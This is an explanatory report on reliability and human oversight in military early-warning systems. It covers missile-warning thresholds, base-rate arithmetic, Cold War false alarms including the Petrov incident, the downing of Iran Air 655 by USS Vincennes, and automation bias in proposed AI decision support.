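# Artificial intelligence in military early warning: reliability, human oversight and records of use

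## How missile warning works and why false alarms are hard to avoid

Early warning means detecting an attack or a dangerous object soon enough for people to protect themselves or respond. The United States built its first warning radars against Soviet bombers in the 1950s and later added satellites and larger radars to watch for missiles. Armed forces now use, or propose to use, artificial intelligence (AI) to find missiles, drones and sea mines. Some of these systems only warn people. Others also direct weapons, so a mistaken detection by them can lead to an engagement, the use of a weapon against a selected target.

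A warning system can fail by warning of a threat that does not exist, called a false alarm, or by failing to warn of a real one, called a missed detection. With nuclear missiles, either error could be catastrophic, and engineers have no record of real attacks from which to learn how often each would happen.

Strategic warning is warning of a missile attack on a country's homeland, and it may inform a decision to use nuclear weapons. Theatre warning alerts forces and civilians in a region at war to shorter-range missiles. Official usage does not always follow these definitions, and some American documents call even the detection of an intercontinental attack "tactical" warning.

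### From the plume to the commander

An intercontinental missile burns its engines for roughly the first four to seven minutes of flight, and its exhaust is hot enough for infrared sensors to detect from orbit. The main American satellites that detect it belong to the Space-Based Infrared System. Some fly in geosynchronous orbit, matching the Earth's rotation, and others follow long elliptical paths (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). The Space Force is building a successor to the system.

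Ground relay stations receive the satellite data and pass them to a control station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. Computers and a duty crew there use the heat detections to produce an event report with a launch point, a time, a probable missile type and a heading. If two satellites view the same plume from different angles, the crew can fix its position in three dimensions. According to Space Operations Command's directive for the units that do this work, *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), the reports then go to the Missile Warning Centers of US Space Command and to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attack on North America. Those centres assess the threat and inform the President, the Canadian prime minister and military commanders.

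Meanwhile, the missile climbs into view of ground radars. The United States has them in Massachusetts, California, Alaska, North Dakota and Greenland, among other places. A radar bounces radio waves off the object itself, so it can keep tracking it after the engines burn out and the satellite can no longer detect the plume.

All this has to happen very fast. Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) gives a minute-by-minute timetable for a Russian attack. The satellite detects the plume about one minute after launch. By minute four, the crews at NORAD and at US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, must report no, medium or high confidence that a missile threatens North America. If their confidence is medium or high, officers contact the President between minutes four and nine. The radars pick up the missiles between minutes ten and fifteen. A President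 who wanted to fire before the first warheads landed, at about minute 27, would have to choose a response by about minute 17. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), missiles fired from submarines near the coast might take half as long to arrive. The same steps would have to fit into that time.

Strategic Command divided the work into three roles in an instruction on missile warning known as SI 534-16. The instruction dates from September 2011, and later orders may have superseded it. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy through a freedom-of-information request, and its director published a close reading: Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. The roles are:

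- **Detection:** picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare and interference, and from the satellites already known to be in orbit.
- **Discrimination:** working out, from features such as location and direction, whether the event threatens the United States or its interests. More generally, discrimination means deciding whether a detected object is a threat, and of what kind.
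- **Notification:** sending the result to command centres, by computer or by voice, so that they know who launched what, when and where.

Strategic Command added that each role has a rate of anomalous reports. Operators can adjust that rate, but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". Equipment has improved since 2011, and the rates may well be lower now. The aurora and solar glare still occur, though, so the statement probably applies to newer equipment too.

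Missile launches are far more common than attacks on the United States, so much of missile warning depends on discrimination, or telling the two apart. One American squadron reported some 2,700 launches during 2024, more than seven a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Unit that Tracked Iranian Missiles Earns New Honor*. All of these were real missiles that someone had to classify.

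Older figures give an idea of how few detections pass each stage of the sorting. They come from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two American senators who investigated the system after a run of false alerts. At that time the command posts discussed unusual data in a "missile display conference". From January 1979 to June 1980 they held 3,703 routine ones, prompted by physical events that the sensors had picked up or by changes to the sensors themselves. They held another 147 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. They went on to the next level, a "threat assessment conference" with more senior officers, only four times, two of them during the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. Nobody had ever convened the last level, the "missile attack conference" that brings in the President.

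### Two sensors that rest on different physics

The main protection against a false strategic warning is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a launch with two types of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may look like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite, but there is no object for a radar to track. Infrared data can also help when space debris looks ambiguous on radar, because debris has no burning engine. A false alarm would look like a confirmed attack only if both types of sensor were wrong.

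The Space Force treats this as a requirement. In its 2022 directive, Space Operations Command stated that the outputs of the infrared satellites cannot by themselves provide unambiguous strategic warning. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that an American alert is triggered only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat. This is hard to reconcile with Blair's timetable, in which the President may be on the telephone at minute four and the radars contribute nothing before minute ten. Both accounts can be right if "alert" means the confirmed assessment rather than the first call. In that case, the country's leaders may spend the first few minutes discussing a possible attack with evidence from only one type of sensor.

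A person or program must also decide whether the satellite and the radar have detected the same missile. This is an example of sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one assessment. Turner (1969), in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, described how this might work. The computer takes the missile's path from the satellite data, predicts where a later sensor should find it, and compares the prediction with what that sensor reports. Because the prediction will be slightly off, the match must allow for some error. A stricter match produces fewer false confirmations but leaves more real missiles unconfirmed. Turner added that false detections by different systems may not be independent, in which case the second sensor is a weaker check than it appears.

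Dual phenomenology also does little to prevent missed detections. If neither sensor picks up a threat, there is no alert to check. Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast to reach their targets undetected.

### One standard for the homeland and another for the battlefield

In SI 534-16, Strategic Command set two standards. Strategic warning must be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous" because there is little room for error. For theatre warning, the command described a strategy called "assured" warning. Short-range missiles arrive so soon that if crews wait for certainty, their report may come too late to help, so they give priority to speed and accept that more of the reports will be false.

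In peacetime, an operator in the theatre system has to take two separate actions to release a missile message, which guards against accidental release. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* describes how American crews responded when Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones at Israel in April 2024. A tone sounded for each possible missile. An operator checked its trajectory and flight profile, a second experienced operator confirmed the reading, and the crew notified an operations centre, which worked out which sites were in the danger area and contacted them. Troops in the region ran for shelter. If one of those warnings had been false, some soldiers would have taken cover unnecessarily, which is much less harmful than a warning that comes too late. A false strategic warning could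 do far more harm, which is the reason for having two standards.

It is less clear how far the two standards still differ. In its 2022 directive, Space Operations Command asks for "unambiguous" warning of theatre launches as well as strategic ones. The Space Force may want to close the gap, or the word may have become a stock phrase. The equipment was never fully separate. As Hayes notes, the same satellites and control station serve both kinds of warning, so bad data or a fault in the shared part could affect both at once.

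Hayes also objects to the word "unambiguous". Real-world information usually reaches people in a degraded state, and Hayes argues that designing a system on the assumption of unambiguous data is likely to be misleading, "if not delusional". Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, similarly uses Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 to argue that the category gives policymakers a false sense of security. Copple's argument is about intelligence reports, so it applies only partly to sensor data. The term makes sense as a rule that crews should not report an attack as certain until the second type of sensor confirms it, but it is a much poorer description of what leaders will actually receive in the first ten minutes.

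### Moving the alarm threshold

Suppose a computer scores every heat source on how closely it resembles a missile, and raises an alarm above a certain score. Some glints of sunlight will score higher than some real missiles under cloud or at an awkward angle, so no threshold can separate the two groups cleanly. Lowering the threshold catches more missiles but also causes more false alarms. Hart and Goldwater called the search for the right balance "a continuing problem".

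Turner's simple, hypothetical example shows how steep the trade-off between false warnings and missed attacks can be. The system counts apparent launches and gives a warning once the count within five minutes reaches a threshold. An attack consists of 20 missiles, and the system has a 70% chance of detecting each one. Natural phenomena also produce 20 false detections an hour. With the threshold at 11, the system gives about 1.5 false warnings a year and misses about one attack in twenty. The rest of this table applies Turner's formulas to the neighbouring thresholds.

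| Detections needed within five minutes | Chance of missing a 20-missile attack | False warnings per year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5% | 49 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 9 |
| 11 | 4.8% | 1.5 |
| 12 | 11% | 0.23 |
| 13 | 23% | 0.03 |

Raising the threshold from 11 to 12 cuts false warnings from three every two years to about one every four years, but more than doubles the chance of missing the attack. A high threshold also means that an attacker who knows it could launch many missiles without setting off the alarm. At a threshold of 11, a salvo of ten would not trigger it.

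The false-warning rate also depends heavily on the background rate of false detections. If false detections fell from 20 an hour to 10, the threshold of 11 would produce one false warning in about 600 years. But Turner's model assumes that false detections arrive singly and at random. They arrive in pairs when two sensors register the same natural event and the computer counts it twice. Turner took a system tuned to give two false warnings a year and made all its false detections arrive in pairs, keeping their total number the same. The system then gave 149 false warnings a year. A designer who knew the average rate of false detections, but not how they cluster, could be wrong about the false-warning rate by a factor of seventy or more.

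Turner said the threshold should depend on what people will do with the warning. A message that only puts bomber crews on alert can be wrong a couple of times a year, but one that might trigger a nuclear launch needs a far higher threshold and confirmation from another source. Raising the threshold until false alarms disappear is not an option, because the alarm would then hardly ever sound. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a mathematical paper on systems that flag suspects, similarly argues that flags become perfectly reliable only as their number approaches zero.

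### Why a very accurate system can still be wrong almost every time

The threshold determines how often the system errs. How much to trust a particular alarm also depends on the base rate, which is how often the real threat occurs among all the events the system examines. People tend to overlook it. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012), a paper on the search for extraterrestrial signals, illustrates its effect with a million radio signals, ten of them artificial, and a detector that is right 99.9% of the time about both kinds. The detector will correctly flag about ten artificial signals and wrongly flag about a thousand natural ones, so only about 1% of its flags will be right.

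Missile attacks are much rarer than that. The figures in this example are invented, and the real ones are secret or unknown. A warning system examines 10,000 heat sources a day and wrongly flags one in a million as an attack. The chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 per year, and the system would detect one 99% of the time.

Over a year the system examines 3.65 million heat sources, which gives 3.65 false alarms. Real alarms come at a rate of 0.001 × 0.99, or 0.00099 a year. The share of alarms that are real is then

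real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms) = 0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 3.65),

or about 1 in 3,700. The system is right about 999,999 harmless heat sources in every million, and yet an officer who hears the alarm on an ordinary day should be almost certain that it is false.

Even if the system caught every attack instead of 99% of them, still only about 1 in 3,650 alarms would be real. Cutting false alarms to one in ten million would raise that share to about 1 in 370. Adding a second sensor would help most. If a radar wrongly confirms one false alarm in a thousand and correctly confirms 99% of real attacks, confirmed false alarms occur about once in 270 years, and roughly one confirmed alarm in five is real. Dual phenomenology relies on this arithmetic, which holds only if the radar's errors are independent of the satellite's.

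Even with two excellent sensors, four in five confirmed alarms in this example are false because attacks are so rare.

The base rate also changes with events. If the chance of an attack on a given day rose to 1 in 100 during a severe crisis, the same satellite system would produce, on average, 0.01 false alarms and 0.0099 real ones that day, so an alarm would be about as likely to be true as false. Officers are therefore right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis. But nobody can measure the chance of an attack on a particular day. If leaders overestimate it, they will put too much trust in a false alarm when they are most ready to act on one.

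### Where AI could come in, and how to check it

AI could take over several tasks in this chain. It could filter out glare and other noise, classify the remaining signals by missile type and target, combine reports from different sensors, and recommend a response. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly for warning and decision support, with software that recognises patterns in sensor data and merges many feeds faster than people can.

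Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) that AI might reduce both false alarms and missed detections. In principle, a better classifier can do this by separating the scores of glints and missiles more widely, so that any given threshold produces fewer errors of both kinds. But someone would still have to choose the threshold, and attacks would still be just as rare. In the invented example, an unconfirmed alarm on an ordinary day would be more likely true than false only if the AI wrongly flagged fewer than one heat source in three billion.

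AI that recommends actions comes closer to the decision than AI that filters data. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and expects it to be worst under the stress and time pressure of a crisis. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a President's decision on nuclear use. A person who has four minutes to review a recommendation displayed with high confidence may satisfy that rule while giving the recommendation little scrutiny.

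Engineers in other dangerous fields handle such doubts with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers making a safety case for the invented system would have to show where the figure of one in a million came from, whether it holds in every season and for every kind of background, and what the crews would do with three or four false alarms a year. Some of that evidence is hard to get because, as Turner observed, nobody can test a missile warning system on a real attack. Engineers can only run limited tests, watch other countries' missile trials and infer the rest.

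An audit log, a protected record of what a system received, what it reported and what people then did, would help reviewers study past errors. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 nobody had kept records of the false messages caused by faulty computers and communications equipment in the warning system. NORAD's spokesmen could only estimate that there were two or three a year. By 2011, the message processor described in SI 534-16 tracked and recorded the warning data that passed through it. Those records cover what the machines sent to one another, but to judge whether people relied on a warning too much or too little, a reviewer would also need to know what the officers on duty saw and decided.

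## The false missile alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Both superpowers had false missile alarms during the Cold War, and three episodes are documented well enough to reconstruct. In November 1979 and June 1980, the American sensors worked correctly, but errors arose in the computers that processed their data or passed it on. In September 1983, the error was in detection, when the Soviet satellite system registered sunlight as missile launches.

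### Exercise data on the live displays

On 9 November 1979, the screens in NORAD's underground command post in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the attack on the screens as an unmistakable all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos.

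The armed forces began to react before anyone knew whether the attack was real. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency airborne command post took off without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft.

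Officers recognized the alarm as false when they checked the satellite data and found no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists says this took six minutes. In another posting, the National Security Archive says that screens showed 1,400 missiles and that NORAD reached its conclusion after eight minutes. Six minutes may be the time officers took to find that satellites had not confirmed the attack, and eight the time NORAD took to reach its formal assessment.

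Three command centres showed the same attack because all three displayed the output of the same NORAD computers, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Only data taken directly from the sensors could show that the attack was false.

NORAD was using its live warning computers to test software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data crossed into the regular warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate exactly how the data had crossed over. In a letter of March 1980 he was still unsure whether to blame a person, a computer or both.

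NORAD staff had recognised the danger of testing on live computers. They told Senator Gary Hart that they had recommended a separate test system but their superiors had refused it for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force paid for one. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, put the cost at $16 million. The new facility was a working equivalent of the warning computers, located at a different site. This was a sensible repair even though nobody fully understood the fault, because test data could not leak into the live system from a separate one.

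The alarm also worried the Soviet leadership. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and American officials replied that the message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, privately agreed with Brezhnev on the main point, writing that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them was disturbing.

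### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, reaching 200 according to the National Security Archive. SAC officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no indication of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because bombers on the ground would have only minutes to escape a real attack.

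The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Soon afterwards, SAC's screens showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines.

Hart and Goldwater interviewed Air Force personnel for their Senate inquiry and found that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes. The officers gave three reasons. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts had different numbers on their screens. SAC and the Pentagon could check the first point themselves because they received data directly from the satellites and from the radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles, as well as NORAD's processed reports.

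Ending the alert took longer than recognising the error. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, the second of the three levels of warning conference, to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under the standing procedures, a conference at that level also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

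Hart and Goldwater praised the officers but noted "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were wrong. The senators asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack if stray data had come just before it, but this can't be determined from the incident.

The error arose in messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check that the communication lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty integrated circuit in the device that assembled them randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, so 000 might become 002 in one message and 200 in another. One command post might receive a false number while another did not.

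The failed circuit's 46-cent price is the best-known fact about the incident, but it is slightly misleading because electronic components fail all the time. This failure produced an attack warning because the messages used to check the line differed from a report of nuclear war by only a few digits. GAO blamed inadequate software checks on outgoing messages, and NORAD's own command post had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts.

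A 3 a.m. telephone call described in a memoir by the former White House official Robert Gates probably belongs to this alarm. William Odom called Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, whom he served as military assistant, and reported first 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour of the alarm and the number 2,200, which a fault that turned zeros into twos could easily produce. Odom is also recorded as monitoring the Pentagon's conference call that night. But Gates blames exercise tapes, which points to November, so the story may combine two events.

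### How engineers traced the fault

To find the source of the error, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration as on 3 June and waited for the error to recur. It recurred at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June. SAC and the Pentagon again received false reports of a missile attack, and SAC's crews again started their engines. The separate test facility did not begin operating until late September, so the engineers were looking for the fault on the live system, and their search caused the second alarm.

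Official records disagree about how far that second alarm went. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written the same day, states that officers contained it before it reached the level of a threat assessment conference. GAO's 1981 report lists 6 June among the dates of such conferences, but Hart and Goldwater leave it out.

The repeat helped investigators narrow the search to one circuit, but they had trouble proving that it was responsible. Three laboratories ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins as a cause, and Ford Aerospace, a contractor, concluded that the chip had caused the June events. But in July, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD had "been unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests". Brown's statement does not contradict the Senate account, since an intermittent fault can recur in a running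 system and then never appear on a test bench. The chip is still the most likely cause, and investigators got much further than they had with the 1979 alarm.

They could repeat the error because they knew how the system had been set up on 3 June. The differing numbers at the command posts also suggested a transmission fault, since a sensor error should have reached everyone in much the same form. A smaller version of the same alarm had occurred on 28 May, before the first large one, but the public did not learn of it until the National Security Archive published the documents in 2012. If NORAD had routinely logged and investigated such faults, its engineers might have found this one before it sent bomber crews to their aircraft.

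The repairs dealt with the message system as well as the chip:

- NORAD changed the line checks to a format that contained no missile numbers.
- New software traced each message through its preparation, to confirm that what went out matched what had gone in.
- A new display let NORAD's staff see what the other command posts were receiving, and an alarm sounded if a real warning message went out.
- SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

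The first three changes each added an automatic check or a better source of information, because people alone had not caught the error early enough. The fourth turned something SAC's officers could already do into a rule.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war, because people evaluated the data at every step and only they could order action. GAO was less reassuring in testimony to Congress in 1985, saying that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements differ less than they seem to, since starting a bomber's engines is far less serious than ordering an attack. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, points out that the circumstances were favourable, and that officers might have gone further if one of the alarms had coincided with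 a Soviet missile test or come during a serious crisis. Sagan also argues that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape allowed officials to avoid asking whether they had designed the command system badly.

### A thousand possible threats in seven years

These alarms were rare exceptions in a routine of constant checking. Hayes reproduces a table of the warning conferences in each year from 1977 to 1983, based on NORAD's figures.

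| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Officers met 999 times to evaluate a possible threat to North America, and six times they went on to hold a threat assessment conference. No attack was under way on any of these occasions.

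Real objects triggered the other two threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980. In October 1979 a radar picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and in March 1980 one of four missiles in a Soviet training exercise seemed to be on a path that might reach the United States. GAO considered the computer errors preventable but expected that mistakes like these two could happen again, because nobody can design a system for every exception.

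Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without setting off alerts, so the zeros for those years do not mean that the equipment stopped failing. NORAD had changed its procedures and would probably halt the process if the sensor site did not confirm the report. Meanwhile, the number of conferences on possible threats increased almost sixfold in seven years. Hayes notes that no equivalent figures for today's system are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether its officers face more or fewer of these decisions.

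### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites. The computers indicated that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, and later four more. Relations between the two countries were very poor. Earlier that month the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

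Petrov decided the alarm was false. In interviews after the Cold War he gave several reasons. His training had taught him that an American first strike would be massive, since its purpose would be to destroy the Soviet ability to retaliate, and five missiles could not do that. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars had also detected nothing to support the warning after several minutes.

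The last reason was weaker than the others because Soviet ground radars could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so they would also have found nothing in the first part of a real attack. SAC's officers in 1980 could check a suspicious display against working sensors that should already have detected the missiles, whereas Petrov had to judge before ground radar could help him much. His judgment was confirmed only later, when no missiles arrived.

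Investigators traced the alarm to a rare alignment of sunlight, high-altitude clouds and the satellites' long elliptical orbits. Engineers later fixed the problem by checking the data against a satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above the same point on the equator and so views the clouds from a different angle.

Petrov recalled that his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to describe the incident in the duty log. He thought the log was a pretext, and that rewarding him would have meant punishing the influential scientists responsible for the faulty system. General Yuri Votintsev, who first heard Petrov's report, recalled instead that Petrov's correct actions had been "duly noted". The evidence for the reprimand is therefore mainly Petrov's own account, which may be true even though he had an obvious interest in how people remembered that night.

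A gap in the log would affect the historical record as well as Petrov's career. Accounts still differ on whether he notified his superiors after deciding that the first alarm was false. A record made at the time could have settled this, and it might also have preserved his reasons before years of interviews could alter his account of them.

### What Petrov's decision proves

People often cite Petrov's case as proof that a human must remain in the chain of nuclear decisions, and it supports part of that claim. He knew things that the computer's assessment left out, such as how a first strike would probably look and how little experience anyone had with the new satellites. He could also doubt the system as a whole, which its computers could not do because they only applied their designers' rules.

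One correct decision is very weak evidence of how often officers decide correctly. An officer who was right only half the time would still have had an even chance of judging the 1983 alarm correctly. Adding the alarms of 9 November 1979 and 3 and 6 June 1980 gives four correct outcomes in a row, but the sample is still small. Officers who misjudged one such alarm in five would get four in a row right about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The sample is also biased, because a mistake that led to nuclear war would probably have ended the series.

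The 999 American evaluations are a large sample, and they show that officers can routinely dismiss false alarms. However, someone who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have been right all 999 times, and right in Petrov's position as well. Because the record includes no real attack, it cannot be used to distinguish good judgement from a fixed habit of disbelief, or to estimate how often officers would miss a real attack.

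Petrov's main argument was that five missiles were too few for a first strike. The same reasoning would have suggested that the false alarm of 1979, when NORAD's screens showed 1,400 missiles, was a real attack. It could also have led an officer to dismiss a small real attack or an unauthorised launch.

The case also shows little about how people compare with modern AI. Oko's software followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, in which a program learns to classify signals from examples. Engineers could have written Petrov's rule about the size of an attack into the 1983 software, and they later automated the comparison with a second satellite. A machine-learning system might have recognised the glint if its training data had included similar ones, but this alignment was rare, so it might also have failed in the same way.

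The stronger case for human judgement is that engineers cannot list in advance everything that might make a warning suspicious. To act on signs they did not anticipate, an officer needs time to think, authority to disagree with the computer and, preferably, other data to check the warning against. SAC's officers had such data in June 1980, while Petrov had very little in the first few minutes.

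## Misidentified aircraft: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

During the false missile alarms of the Cold War, officers doubted what their displays wrongly showed, and nobody fired. Two later cases ended in deaths. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Unlike the Cold War warning systems, those on Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries also directed weapons.

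People who rely on a machine can accept a wrong display, the typical result of automation bias, or disbelieve a correct one. Psychologists call the second error algorithm aversion when it comes from a general preference for human judgement. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong display. What happened aboard Vincennes was more complicated, though writers on military AI sometimes cite it as an example of a crew disbelieving a correct display.

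### Seven minutes in the Persian Gulf

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar to its computers, displays and missiles. The fullest public account of the shooting is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and comments by two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe.

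On the morning of 3 July, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. Its route led towards the ship. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and American intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. One of the ship's two guns then jammed. The crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

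Ships identify aircraft partly through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The ship sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Only military aircraft reply in Mode II, while both civilian and military aircraft can reply in Mode III. Flight 655 replied only in Mode III, with code 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit. But the sailor supervising identification saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced an F-14 over the internal network.

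Fogarty concluded that the reply had come from another aircraft. The supervisor had selected Flight 655 on his console as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His IFF unit accepted replies only from a small area, which did not follow the selected aircraft unless the operator moved it by hand. The area stayed over Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the signal unusually far. The supervisor probably saw a genuine military reply and attached it to the wrong aircraft, an error closer to accepting a misleading display than to rejecting a correct one.

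The crew warned the aircraft repeatedly on the military and civilian distress frequencies and got no answer. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy after take-off to listen, and noted that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed. One officer told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited. In the 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, the sailor who coordinated tactical information reported that the aircraft was descending. It was still climbing when two missiles hit it, about seven minutes after the ship's radar had first picked it up.

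### The crew's account and the recorded data

Vincennes recorded its radar and computer data on magnetic tape. The Navy sent the tapes to a laboratory in Virginia, where analysts reconstructed the flight second by second. This table compares their results with the crew's reports and recollections.

| Point in the flight | What crew members reported or recalled | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
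| Identification, three to four minutes before the engagement | Mode II code 1100 and Mode III code 6675 | Mode III code 6760 only |
| 25 nautical miles from the ship | 12,000 feet | 8,400 feet, climbing |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet (one operator), 7,700 feet (another) | 11,000 feet, climbing |
| Final minute before launch | 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots | 12,000 feet, climbing at 380 knots |
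| Missile launch, 10 nautical miles | Between 6,000 and 10,000 feet | 12,950 feet |
| Missile impact, 8 nautical miles | 7,000 feet | 13,500 feet |

Several sailors remembered the figure of 7,800 feet, and the ship repeated it in its report to superiors that evening. One sailor said he had not been able to get it out of his mind. The tapes show that Flight 655 passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Fogarty used this to explain one operator's recollection, and it may explain the others. If so, the sailors remembered a real altitude but placed it at the wrong moment, and nobody could have discovered the error by questioning them.

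The tapes also allowed investigators to reconstruct which buttons some operators had pressed, so Fogarty knew that the identification supervisor had kept Flight 655 selected for so long. He could also rule out a computer error that confused two aircraft. Without the recordings, he would have had to weigh the Vincennes crew's testimony against that of the crew on the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, who recalled a climbing aircraft and whose captain had judged it harmless. Three other Vincennes crew members supported the claim of a descent, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that belief independently.

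The Pentagon's first public account contained similar errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said the airliner was diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor, about three miles from the centreline.

Analysts could not extract data from the display system that served the captain and his senior officers, so they could not determine what those officers had done at their consoles. The large screens in front of the officers did not show altitude, which appeared on small readouts at individual stations. Rogers preferred to get it from his operators. His chief air-warfare adviser had a readout in front of him. Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, but the adviser passed on the report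 of a descent without checking. "I had no reason to doubt them," the adviser said of the sailors who made the report.

Aegis measured the aircraft's position, speed and altitude and recorded its IFF replies, and the crew had to decide from these what kind of aircraft it was. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The investigation does not support the account in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this.

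It is not certain that anyone disbelieved the altitude. The adviser who did not check it had relied on other people. A Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the tactical coordinator was so sure of an F-14 attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit it. Fogarty also considered the simpler explanation that the coordinator had confused the aircraft's altitude with its distance, which was falling as it climbed, or that others had mistaken his reports of distance for reports of altitude.

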